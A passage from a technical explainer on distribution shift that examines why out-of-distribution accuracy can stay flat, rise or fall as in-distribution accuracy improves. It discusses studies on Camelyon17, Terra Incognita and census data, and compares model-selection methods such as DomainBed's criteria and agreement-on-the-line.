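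In the feature example, a model with 80% ID accuracy and 60% OOD accuracy, where *s* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.5, can lie on two different lines. If better models make more use of source-only features, OOD accuracy stays at 60%. If they make more use of shared features, the next model might score 90% ID and 80% OOD. The two sources are the same in both cases, so the shift is equally severe. Severity limits what models can carry over, but the slope also depends on which features the better models use more.

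### When the labels change meaning

OOD accuracy can also stay flat when every feature works as it did in training but the same input has a different correct answer in the new source, for example because two hospitals define a disease differently. The diagnosis changes in this way between the original dataset pairs in PRISM.

Suppose there are two classes, and the old and new definitions agree on a share *q* of the new cases. A model applies the old definition correctly to a share *a* of them. If its errors are unrelated to the disagreements between the definitions, its accuracy under the new definition is

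*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*a*.

The slope is 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the share of cases on which the two definitions agree. If they always agree, accuracy rises one for one with *a*. If they agree on 90% of cases, the slope is 0.8. At 55% agreement, improving *a* from 60% to 95% raises accuracy only from 51% to 54.5%. At 50% the line is flat, and below 50% better models do worse. A flat line therefore requires the two definitions to be almost unrelated on the new data, so small disagreements over borderline cases are a poor explanation for it.

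A model that already recognises everything it was trained to recognise needs labels that follow the new definition. Removing backgrounds or adding varied images, the remedies for source-only features, won't help.

You can't distinguish the two causes using only unlabelled data from the new source. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, without assumptions about the shift, nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy on the new source, even with complete knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs. This is because the same inputs could have different labels, which would give the classifier a different error rate. Estimation becomes possible if, for instance, the new inputs all fall within the range of the training inputs and each input keeps its label probabilities. A new definition breaks the second assumption, and a new scanner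 or background may break the first.

The relation between inputs and label can also change when the label's definition stays the same. In tabular data, a variable missing from the dataset may affect the outcome and be distributed differently in the new region, as with English ability in the Puerto Rico example. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes the point that, after such a change, the training data may provide little information about the new region. It considers 7,650 pairs of places in three census datasets. Its method uses a language model to represent each row, so it can add background information about the region, and then adapts the result with a few labelled examples from that region.

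It is still uncertain how often changed relations cause poor transfer. In the regional examples described earlier, Liu and colleagues attributed most of the drop in accuracy to these changes. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* found no clear relationship between the size of the drop and how much the relations changed, and suggests that changes in the inputs may matter more. It also found that ID and OOD accuracy rose together across its datasets and types of model. The two studies chose their data differently, so both may be right about their own examples, but neither establishes that OOD accuracy stays flat as ID accuracy rises.

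### Noisy labels and the falling line

Errors in the training labels can turn a rising line into a falling one. Sanyal and colleagues, who showed this on satellite images, attribute it to nuisance features, meaning features irrelevant to the task. A model can't fit a wrong label using the features that determine the right one, so to fit every training label it has to use nuisance features to memorise the errors. This makes it sensitive to any shift in those features.

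They first demonstrated the effect on coloured images of handwritten digits. The label showed whether the digit was below five, the colour was correlated with the label, and some labels were wrong. They trained a small neural network until it fitted all the training labels, then tested it on correctly labelled images in which the colour was less informative. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were.

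Their theorem gives sufficient conditions for a linear classifier to fail. The shift leaves the relevant features alone and moves each nuisance feature by a random amount with spread σ. The classifier uses *k* nuisance features, with weights between τ and *M* in size. On average, weighted by the size of the weights, the shift pushes the features by *g* against the classifier's decision. If *C* is the highest score that the classifier gives to any positive case, and *C* is at most *k*τ*g*, then the shift turns a positive decision into a negative one with probability at least

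1 − exp(−*k*(τ*g* − *C*/*k*)² / 2σ²*M*²).

If τ, *M*, *g* and σ are all 1 and *C* is *k*/2, the exponent is −*k*/8. The classifier then reverses at least 63% of its positive decisions with 8 nuisance features and more than 99% with 40, because the effects of small shifts in each feature add up.

More training data can make this worse when some labels are wrong. In simulations with one relevant feature and 299 nuisance features, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised ID accuracy with or without label errors. OOD accuracy also rose when the labels were correct, but it fell when some were wrong, because the classifier used more nuisance features to memorise the growing number of errors. The relation between ID and OOD accuracy was most clearly inverse when the shift pointed directly against the classifier's weights, and it became positive as the shift turned perpendicular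 to them.

These results suggest another way to get a flat line. If the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy changes from positive to negative as the share of wrong labels increases, the average slope should be close to zero somewhere in between. Sanyal and colleagues don't claim this, and the models at that point might scatter widely instead of forming a flat line. If wrong labels did cause a flat line, retraining the same models on corrected labels should make it slope upward.

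## Is the flatness a fact about the shift or about the models tested?

The flatness usually depends on both the shift and the models. The shift limits what a model can carry over, but a flat line describes one set of models on one set of test images, and changing either set can make it disappear. When classes are equally common, the shift alone forces every possible model to the same accuracy only if the new inputs reveal nothing about their labels. In Terra Incognita the inputs do reveal the labels, since people can name the animals in most camera-trap photographs. A good classifier for the new locations therefore exists, even if training on a single camera doesn't lead to it.

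### Camelyon17, one network at a time

The best evidence that a pattern depends on the choice of models comes from Teney and colleagues, who re-examined Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset on which Wenzel and colleagues saw a vertical line. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the dataset's developers had trained with different random seeds. In each network, they froze all but the last layer, a linear classifier, and retrained that layer from ten random starting points for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 ordinary classifiers.

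They also wanted classifiers that ordinary training rarely finds. In a second set of runs, they trained 24 last layers at once on the same frozen network, with the loss

classification loss + λ × Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ,

where the sum covers all training images and all pairs of the 24 classifiers. The gradient ∇gᵢ shows which features most affect the score that classifier *i* gives to its predicted class. For a linear classifier, it is simply the list of weights for that class. The extra term is large when two classifiers rely on the same features, so minimising it pushes them apart. Teney and colleagues used λ = 10 and 24 classifiers because these settings gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

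When Teney and colleagues plotted each network separately, OOD accuracy among the ordinary classifiers fell as ID accuracy rose in nearly all ten cases. The random starting points made little difference, so the trend came from the number of passes through the data. Adding the classifiers trained to differ extended these trends and made them much clearer, often revealing a rise before the fall. Teney and colleagues then put all ten networks in one plot, keeping only the ordinary classifiers from the tenth pass. The falling trends disappeared, and the plot showed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

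Pooling hides the trends because OOD accuracy varies more between networks than among the classifiers from one network. In Teney and colleagues' enlarged plots for one of the two unfamiliar hospitals, the ordinary classifiers from a single network span only about 2 points of ID accuracy and about 2 points of OOD accuracy, while OOD accuracy is about 80% for some networks and 88% for others.

The falling trends are real but small. Although there are 1,000 classifiers, the evidence comes from only ten networks, because the starting points hardly matter and each trend is close to one training path repeated ten times. The vertical line also correctly shows how much finished networks differ from one another, while the separate plots show what happens to one network as training continues.

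### Five more datasets

Teney and colleagues repeated the test on five other datasets, without the method that pushes classifiers apart. They ran several common training methods with ten seeds each and plotted every pass through the data as a separate point.

| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD results |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstracts (WildTime) | Assign a paper to one of 172 categories in a later period | Clear trade-off, within and between training methods |
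| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart when the backgrounds are swapped | Inverse |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Trade-off when the whole network is fine-tuned, minimal when only the last layer is |
| Yearbook portraits (WildTime) | Classify portraits as male or female in another period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
| Hospital readmission (WildTime) | Predict whether a patient returns soon, in another period | Mostly rising |

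They count the first four as showing an inverse pattern to some extent. But for waterbirds and CivilComments, they plot worst-group accuracy on the vertical axis, which is accuracy on the combination of label and background or topic that the model gets wrong most often. A model can lose accuracy on its worst group while gaining on the new data as a whole. So only the abstracts and the portraits show a trade-off in ordinary OOD accuracy, and it is slight on the portraits.

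This is enough to support Teney and colleagues' claim that inverse patterns exist and that nobody should assume, without checking, that out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common inverse patterns are.

### What this implies for a horizontal line

Teney and colleagues re-examined a vertical line, and their datasets did not include Terra Incognita. Their argument applies only partly to horizontal lines, because a tight horizontal row of points leaves less room for hidden trends.

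Suppose all the OOD accuracies in a flat row lie within 4 points of one another. If a network's ID accuracy changes by 2 points during training, the average slope of its OOD accuracy against ID accuracy could be anywhere from −2 to 2 within the row. If its ID accuracy changes by 35 points, the average slope must lie within ±4/35, or about ±0.11. A tight row can therefore contain steep trends only over short ranges of ID accuracy, and following one would raise OOD accuracy by at most 4 points.

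Pooling can also produce a zero slope from two real trends that oppose each other. If the trend within each network has the same slope, the pooled slope is

*b* = *w* × *b*(between) + (1 − *w*) × *b*(within),

where *b*(between) is the slope through the networks' averages and *w* is the share of the variance in ID accuracy that comes from differences between networks. With a slope of 0.5 between networks, a slope of −1 within them and *w* = 2/3, the pooled slope is exactly zero.

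Opposing trends like these can be recognized by the spread of OOD accuracy. If ID accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the two trends alone give OOD accuracy a standard deviation of about 7 points, which makes the plot a cloud by the criteria used earlier, not a flat row. Some of the shapeless clouds on Terra Incognita could contain such trends, since each plot pools nine architectures.

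A more serious limitation is that a flat row covers only the models plotted. Wenzel and colleagues plotted networks after 10 or 100 passes through the data, but not in between. According to Teney and colleagues, earlier work found that pretrained networks lie above the usual line early in fine-tuning and drop back to it later. If the same happened on Terra Incognita, the networks in the flat row would have already lost an early advantage. Saving and testing each network at several points during training would show whether this happened.

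Tuning can also hide a trend. Teney and colleagues criticise the Spawrious benchmark's developers for tuning every method for ID accuracy and then reporting no correlation between ID and OOD results. Spawrious tests for reliance on spurious backgrounds, and all the methods had reached 98% to 99% accuracy on the training source, so the plot covered only a narrow range of ID accuracy.

### A rising line on Terra Incognita

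OOD accuracy does rise with ID accuracy on Terra Incognita when a much larger set of models is tested. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues trained 2,980 models on locations 38, 43 and 100 and tested them on location 46. The models ranged from AlexNet (2012) to recent transformers, some pretrained and others trained from scratch. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on the probit scale was 0.89 (R² = 0.79).

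This result shows that Terra Incognita's photographs don't always produce flat lines, regardless of the training set and models. It doesn't refute the flat lines of Wenzel and colleagues, because these models trained on three locations instead of one and were far more varied. Variety alone can raise a correlation. If weak models score badly everywhere and all the strong ones reach the same OOD accuracy, the correlation across the whole set is clearly positive, even though the line is flat among the strong models.

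### Gains and losses that cancel

OOD accuracy can stay flat while models improve on some new cases and get worse on others. Suppose 40% of the cases belong to group A and 60% to group B, and a better model gains 6 points on group A but loses 4 on group B. The overall change is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.

A flat line from cancellation depends on the mix of cases, so it disappears when the mix changes:

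| Share of group A | Share of group B | Change in OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | −2 points |
| 40% | 60% | 0 points |
| 60% | 40% | +2 points |
| 80% | 20% | +4 points |

Gains and losses can cancel by accident between two models. For accuracy to stay flat across many models, the gains and losses must keep the same ratio from one model to the next, here 6 to 4. Nothing in the training process ensures this, so cancellation is a better explanation for two models than for 108.

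Comparing models image by image helps detect cancellation. In the example, the two models must disagree on at least 4.8% of the images, because the better model corrects 2.4% and misclassifies another 2.4% that the other model got right. If nothing had changed, they would disagree no more than two training runs of the same network do.

Several studies have found groups of cases that could cancel in this way. Teney and colleagues cite Kaplun and colleagues (2022), who found a subset of the CIFAR images, called CIFAR-10-Neg, on which classifiers that do better on the training distribution do worse. They also cite Liang and colleagues (2022), who compared accuracy across subgroups and found curves in which the relation is negative for some models and positive for others. Near the turning point of such a curve, OOD accuracy hardly changes. If it follows a parabola from 40% down to 35% and back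 to 40% as ID accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, then models with ID accuracy between 78% and 82% differ by at most 0.2 points in OOD accuracy, and a study of only those models would report a flat line.

### How many images does it take to remove a trend?

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for such groups systematically. For a given number of test images, their method, OODSelect, looks for the subset of that size with the lowest correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. They chose the images using 60% of the models, tuned the method on another 20%, and reported correlations for the remaining 20%.

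| OOD test set | Correlation, all cases | Selected subset | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 60,000 of 71,433 | −0.02 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 30,000 of 71,433 | −0.99 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 | −0.96 |
| Terra Incognita, location 46 | 0.89 | 1,000 of 6,122 | −0.77 |

The X-ray test also involves a change of hospital. The models were trained on four X-ray collections to tell whether an image shows any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, collected at a single institution. Over the whole test set, the results form a clear rising line, unlike the scatter on tissue slides.

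Removing 11,433 well-chosen X-rays, or 16% of the test set, eliminates the correlation. On an untransformed axis, the trend for the whole set is the weighted average of the trends in its parts. If the remaining 60,000 images show no trend, nearly all of the rise must come from the 16% that were removed. A rising line can therefore depend on a small share of the images, which suggests that a slightly different test set could also change a flat line.

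The correlation of −0.02 has a standard error of 0.20, and a correlation near zero doesn't show that accuracy on the 60,000 images is flat. The subsets also came from a deliberate search. Random subsets of 60,000 X-rays still have a correlation of 0.84, so an ordinary sample of patients would rarely look like the selected one. The effect held on models not used in the search, but it was weaker when those models came from different architecture families. This suggests that the images that produce the effect depend partly on the model.

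Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the images that the models most often got wrong. The correlation was 0.00 for every set, from 10 to 1,000 X-rays, probably because hardly any model got any of these images right, so all of them scored close to zero whatever their ID accuracy. A test set of images that every current model gets wrong can therefore produce a flat line. With only two classes, though, a score near zero suggests wrong labels or misleading features rather than models that have learned nothing relevant.

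### Models that give everyone the same answer

Out-of-distribution accuracy sometimes stays flat because the models' predictions no longer depend on their input. Mattioli and colleagues call this model collapse, and it happened often in their income models. They used census data to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 in 2018, training on California and testing on Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Arkansas and Puerto Rico.

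They trained 934 combinations of model type and settings on the original table, then trained the same combinations on the text-derived version, using four different language models to turn each row into 4,096 numbers. Every model type collapsed on at least some of the text-derived data, and some random forests also collapsed on the original table.

The next table covers 203 settings of CVaR-DRO using numbers from a language model called Linq. CVaR-DRO is a training method that concentrates on the examples with the highest losses. The collapsed models predicted a low income for everyone, which is correct for 62.0% of people in the California test set and 68.9% in the Alabama one.

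| Predicted a low income for everyone in | Models | Position in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| California and Alabama | 37 | A single point at 62.0% ID, 68.9% OOD |
| California only | 24 | A vertical line at 62.0% ID |
| Alabama only | 28 | A horizontal line at 68.9% OOD |
| Neither state | 114 | Elsewhere |

Only the 28 models that collapsed in Alabama but not in California form a horizontal line. Their predictions still varied from person to person in California, so their ID accuracies could differ, but they all had the same accuracy in Alabama. Models that collapse in both states all fall on a single point. For Puerto Rico, with a different language model, 125 of the 203 settings collapsed or nearly collapsed in both places.

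The shift is part of the reason those 28 models collapsed, since they did so only in the new state. But much of the collapse also occurred in California, so a change of state did not cause it. Seven settings of a small neural network collapsed with all four language models, and all seven used the highest of the four learning rates that Mattioli and colleagues tried. If a flat line disappears at a lower learning rate, it is weak evidence of how much the two states differ.

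Accuracy can make a collapsed model look good, because predicting the lower income for everyone in Puerto Rico is 89.4% accurate. Mattioli and colleagues also trained a neural network with well-chosen settings on the numbers from each of four language models. The networks' accuracies in Puerto Rico were 66.6%, 86.5%, 88.0% and 90.1%, so three did worse than the constant answer. But all four had a higher macro F1, between 0.56 and 0.70, compared with 0.47 for the constant answer.

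Collapse doesn't explain every flat accuracy line in these experiments. The line mentioned earlier that matched neither class's share appeared after Mattioli and colleagues applied FTAT, a method that adapts a trained model to unlabelled data from the new state. They didn't establish what caused the flat line.

### Do broader pretraining and larger models lift a flat line?

Broader pretraining and larger networks clearly raise OOD accuracy on many image tasks. Naganuma and colleagues compared a standard network, ResNet-50, with larger networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images. The middle column gives ResNet-50's best result with a training method designed to improve OOD accuracy.

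| Task | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, best special method | Larger network, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| Office-Home | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

The special methods gained 1 or 2 points, while the larger networks gained 6 to 25. But Wenzel and colleagues found rising or vertical lines on all four tasks, so none had a flat line to raise. Naganuma and colleagues also found that ID and OOD accuracy were highly correlated once ID accuracy was high enough, so the gains may be movement along a rising line.

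For Terra Incognita, the leaderboard discussed earlier shows higher OOD accuracy for newer networks, but without ID accuracies it can't settle the question.

Pretraining can greatly change how ID and OOD accuracy are related. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on any examples from the datasets. ID and OOD accuracy rose together on the same subsets where they had been inversely related for other models. The weakest correlation was 0.84 on Terra Incognita and 0.94 on the chest X-rays.

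Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The vision-language models had not learned from the training source in this experiment, so both test sets may have been equally new to them, or they may have seen both during pretraining, since many of the datasets are public. Either way, "old" and "new" images no longer differed in the same way for these models. Whether the flatness belongs to the shift or to the models is therefore partly a matter of definition, because changing the pretraining data also changes the shift.

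The main comparison by Naganuma and colleagues excludes models pretrained on billions of web images because those images might include the OOD test data. A developer who only wants a working classifier may not mind this overlap, but it matters to someone who wants to know how well the classifier will work at a hospital or camera location that the web images don't cover.

More data of the same kind probably won't help as much as different data. Teney and colleagues argue that biases don't vanish with more examples from the same distribution. If cows nearly always stand on grass in the training photographs, adding ten times as many photographs from the same distribution won't change that. Teney and colleagues also cite research that attributes CLIP's robustness to the distribution of its training data rather than the quantity.

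In the census experiments, better general-purpose language models didn't reliably transfer better. The language model Linq ranked 2nd on a public leaderboard for turning text into numbers, and Zeta ranked 177th. The network trained on Zeta's numbers was more accurate than the one trained on Linq's in all six places, by 4 points in California and 21 in Puerto Rico. With only one network per language model, this shows that a higher-ranked model can transfer worse, but it doesn't establish that a low rank is an advantage.

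Pretraining can't raise out-of-distribution accuracy in every case where it stays flat. When the new labels have an unrelated definition, as in GigaPath's move from polyps to lymph nodes, a model can't infer that definition by learning more about images.

### A flat line across all available models

In practice, however, knowing that a better classifier exists doesn't help a hospital that has tested every model it can obtain and found the same accuracy for each, unless it can find that classifier. Teney and colleagues concede that we lack reliable ways to identify models with high OOD accuracy, and many of the classifiers in their plots came from a method designed to produce variety rather than from ordinary development.

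The reply is right about the decision the hospital faces, but it doesn't support a conclusion about the shift. The fact that none of the tested models does better at the new hospital doesn't show that nothing learned at the old hospital is useful there. A single better model trained on the same data would refute that much stronger claim.

Recent results on other kinds of data support distinguishing the two claims. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) examines how well the ranking of a fixed pool of candidate models carries over to deployment. The rank correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77 on molecular tasks, but 0.01 and −0.10 on the Amylase and Hydrophobic Core datasets. The paper attributes the failures to shifts that reorder the candidates, not to OOD data as such. Because the ranking depends on which candidates are included, a different pool could give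 a different correlation under the same shift. Correlations near zero also do not show that the candidates performed equally well.

The set of "all available models" is also often smaller than it needs to be. A typical plot shows only finished networks, but developers could easily save intermediate versions from every training run. Retraining only the last layer also takes little compute, and it gave Teney and colleagues 1,000 classifiers from ten networks. Even that set didn't contain the best achievable model. On Camelyon17, methods that add knowledge about the task have exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' plots.

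## How should a model be chosen when in-distribution accuracy says nothing?

When ID accuracy doesn't predict OOD accuracy, a developer needs labelled data to choose well, preferably from the new source, or else from another source that none of the candidates trained on. When the points form a tight flat line, the candidates have nearly the same OOD accuracy, so a good choice gains a point or two, and the same labels will probably do more good as training data. When the points form a cloud or a vertical line, OOD accuracy varies more, and a good choice can gain tens of points.

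In-distribution (ID) validation means choosing the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training source. The next table applies it to the five invented models used earlier to illustrate each pattern.

| Pattern | Choice by ID validation | Its OOD accuracy | Best OOD accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Model E | 87% | 87% | 0 points |
| Horizontal line | Model E | 10% | 12% | 2 points |
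| Shapeless cloud | Model E | 44% | 57% | 13 points |
| Vertical line | Model C or D | 71% or 62% | 88% | 17 or 26 points |
| Falling line | Model E | 35% | 70% | 35 points |

When OOD accuracy stays flat as ID accuracy rises, choosing a model by ID validation lowers OOD accuracy very little, if at all, but it makes progress look more general than it is. A team that replaces Model A with Model E raises ID accuracy from 60% to 95%, while users at the new source notice no improvement. If the team takes the higher score as a sign of robustness, it may stop looking for ways to improve accuracy at the new source.

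ID accuracy is still a sensible tie-breaker if the model will also handle cases from the old source. If 30% of its future cases come from there, replacing Model A with Model E raises overall accuracy by about 10 points, even though accuracy on the new source stays the same.

### What is OOD validation worth?

OOD validation means choosing by accuracy on labelled data from a source that the candidates didn't train on. Suppose there are 20 candidates, and their true accuracies on the new source follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each measured accuracy also contains independent noise with standard deviation τ. Compared with a random pick, the candidate with the highest measured accuracy is better by an average of

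1.87 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²),

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. If σ and τ are both 1 point, the gain is 1.3 points. ID validation gains 1.87 × *r* × σ, where *r* is the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, so it gains nothing if the two are unrelated.

| Basis for the choice | Gain if σ is 1 point | Gain if σ is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy, unrelated to OOD accuracy | 0 points | 0 points |
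| ID accuracy, correlation 0.5 | 0.9 points | 9.3 points |
| Measured OOD accuracy, noise of 1 point | 1.3 points | 18.6 points |
| True OOD accuracy | 1.9 points | 18.7 points |

With 2,000 independent test images, an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 1 point. If out-of-distribution accuracy stays flat and varies little between models, labelling that many images to choose a model would therefore gain only 1.3 points of accuracy.

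The chosen model's score is also higher than its true accuracy. With σ and τ both at 1 point, the score is 2.6 points above the candidates' average, and half of that lead is luck. The developer needs fresh labelled data to measure the model's true accuracy.

### Should developers still maximise ID accuracy?

Wenzel and colleagues advise practitioners who want better OOD accuracy to focus on ID accuracy. Of all the measures they could compute from a single dataset, ID classification error best predicted OOD error, with an average rank correlation of about 0.49. They also never saw a trend of OOD accuracy falling as ID accuracy rose, so maximising ID accuracy seemed safe.

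An average of 0.49 can combine very different results. If the correlation were close to 1 on half the tasks and close to 0 on the other half, ID validation would work very well on the first half and be useless on the second. Wenzel and colleagues warn that the average isn't a correlation in the statistical sense. They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that explain many measurements. One of the four factors they found appeared in almost every OOD measure and in no others, so part of OOD performance didn't show up in measurements on the training source.

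Other measurements on the training source didn't reliably predict OOD accuracy either. Wenzel and colleagues added 17 kinds of artificial corruption to the ID test images, each at five levels of severity. Error on these images had an average rank correlation of 0.44 with OOD error, but only 0.01 after they removed the part of OOD error that ID error already predicted. Calibration is also a risky substitute, because its correlation with OOD accuracy was strongly positive on Terra Incognita and strongly negative on the satellite images of FMoW. A developer would need labels from the new source to know which relationship holds there.

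Wenzel and colleagues report that the most reliable selection procedure they considered was to compare models on labelled data from other out-of-distribution sources. For example, they predicted how accurate a network fine-tuned on camera location 38 would be at location 43 from its average accuracy at locations 46 and 100.

Teney and colleagues object that choosing models by ID validation discards those that could show the approach is wrong. As an example, they cite Angarano and colleagues, who found that modern network architectures did better on new sources than special training methods. That study kept only the models with the highest ID accuracy and trained each one for a fixed, large number of passes through the data, so it couldn't have found a method that gives up some ID accuracy for higher OOD accuracy.

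Teney and colleagues also found these trade-offs between epochs of a single training run on the preprint abstracts and the waterbirds, so ID validation was a poor guide to when to stop training as well as to which method to use. They recommend tracking performance on several distributions.

When OOD accuracy is flat, following Wenzel and colleagues' advice neither raises nor lowers it, because the average correlation behind that advice comes mostly from other pairs of datasets. Teney and colleagues' objection matters little for choosing among the models being compared, since they are nearly equal on the new source, but it matters much more for how the team selected those models. If the team kept only the version with the highest ID accuracy from each training run, nobody knows whether the discarded versions were better on the new source.

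### DomainBed's three selection criteria

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a testbed for methods that train on several sources in order to do well on a new one. Researchers call each source a domain. The paper treats model selection as part of the learning problem, because choosing a model requires an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones. DomainBed offers three criteria:

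| Criterion | Procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Hold back 20% of each training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them | The new domain resembles the training domains |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Train without one domain, test on that domain, and repeat for each; then retrain on all of them with the settings that had the highest average | The training domains and the new one come from a common population of domains |
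| Test-domain validation, or "oracle" | Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the new domain | Labels from the new domain are available |

Training-domain validation is the same as ID validation, and the oracle is OOD validation on the new source. DomainBed limits the oracle to 20 evaluations on the new domain per method, one for each choice of settings, using only the final version of each model. Even so, the paper doesn't accept the oracle as a valid way to benchmark methods for unseen domains, because it uses labels from those domains. This objection doesn't apply to a hospital choosing a model for its own use with some of its own labelled cases.

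The next table gives the OOD accuracy of standard training, averaged over the test domains, when each criterion chose among 20 random settings.

| Dataset | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Oracle | Oracle's gain over training-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% | 6.5 points |
| Rotated digits | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% | 0.1 points |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 points |
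| PACS | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.1% | 1.4 points |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.3% | 67.1% | −0.4 points |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% | 5.5 points |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% | 0.4 points |

Oracle selection raised accuracy more on Terra Incognita than on any other dataset except the coloured digits, where the relation between image and label changes from one domain to another. On Terra Incognita, the selection criterion mattered more than the training method. Accuracy across nine methods ranged from 46.1% to 49.3% with training-domain validation, and from 50.9% to 53.1% with the oracle.

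So the candidates on Terra Incognita differed in accuracy. If ID validation had been no better than a random pick, a gain of 5.5 points from 20 candidates would imply a standard deviation of about 3 points between them. That spread is compatible with the flat lines for training on a single location, and DomainBed's random settings may include some poor ones. Near-identical frames could also have inflated the gain if they appeared in both the selection data and the test data.

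Leave-one-domain-out gives weak results, even though Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy on other unfamiliar sources predicts OOD accuracy best. The two procedures test different models. Wenzel and colleagues tested the networks they were choosing among, whereas leave-one-domain-out tests models trained on fewer domains, then uses the winning settings to train a different model on all of them. The best settings for two camera locations may not be the best for three, and an average over three held-out locations covers only a small sample of the world's locations.

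### Can a benchmark show which criterion to use?

DomainBed made comparisons fairer. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that DomainBed showed earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation. Later critics argue that its protocol can still give misleading results.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways that information about the new domain can leak into the test. First, even without the oracle, researchers can narrow the range of settings beforehand to values they know work well on the test domain. Second, the labelled ImageNet photographs used for pretraining may resemble the test domain. On Office-Home, a ResNet-50 pretrained on these photographs averaged 67.9% accuracy when Yu and colleagues retrained only its last layer, and 65.5% when they fine-tuned the whole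 network. With a form of pretraining that uses no labels, the order reversed, with 43.4% for the last layer and 57.3% for the whole network. They conclude that accuracy on the new domain often comes mainly from pretraining rather than from the training domains.

To reduce the first leak, they recommend testing each model on several new domains. They compared the oracle with ID validation on four groups of three test domains from DomainNet and NICO++, a collection of photographs taken in varied surroundings. The oracle added 0.07 to 1.26 points of accuracy when it could pick different settings for each domain, but only 0.04 to 0.72 points when it had to pick one setting for all three. Part of the gain from OOD validation is therefore specific to the domain used for validation.

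A second criticism concerns the datasets. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues found that OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy on most popular datasets. They also derived conditions under which a shift reveals whether a model relies on spurious features. The relationship between ID and OOD accuracy disappears under these conditions, so the success of ID validation on the popular datasets is poor evidence that it will work where spurious features matter.

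Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates this with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on held-out images from the same collection, so ID validation may favour it. But it would miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. The article reports that Salaudeen and colleagues recommend prioritising benchmarks where OOD accuracy doesn't rise with ID accuracy, and considering criteria other than ID accuracy when choosing a model. They also warn that averaging over datasets can hide important differences.

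However, a dataset can lack a rising line and still be a poor test. If every model scores at chance on the new source, a model that relies on the chest tube gets the same score as one that relies on the lung itself. Developers can't use a benchmark with a flat line to compare selection criteria, because none of the criteria finds a better model.

### Agreement between models on unlabelled data

Unlabelled data from a new source is usually much easier to get than labelled data. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use it to check whether ID accuracy is a safe guide for choosing a model. They count how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. They then plot each pair's agreement on the new source against its agreement on the training source, with both axes on the probit scale.

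When OOD accuracy rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy (R² of at least 0.95), OOD agreement also rose linearly with in-distribution agreement, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracy trend was weak (R² of at most 0.75), the agreement trend was weak too.

| Dataset | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
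| FMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 points |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 points |

The last column refers to estimates of OOD accuracy that Baek and colleagues derived from agreement. If *a* is the slope of the agreement line, their more accurate method starts from the following relation for two models, with every quantity on the probit scale:

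average OOD accuracy = OOD agreement + *a* × (average ID accuracy − ID agreement).

Suppose two models each have 90% ID accuracy and agree on 88% of the ID cases and 75% of the OOD cases. With a slope of 1, the estimate is 0.67 + 1.28 − 1.17, or 0.78, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 78%. The method solves such equations for all pairs of models at once. Versions saved during a single training run gave nearly as good a fit as models from separate runs, so the method doesn't need many runs.

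Without any labels, the agreement plot can show that ID validation is unsafe, as it would have on Camelyon17. But it doesn't show whether the models' OOD accuracies are flat or scattered, which determines how much the choice of model matters.

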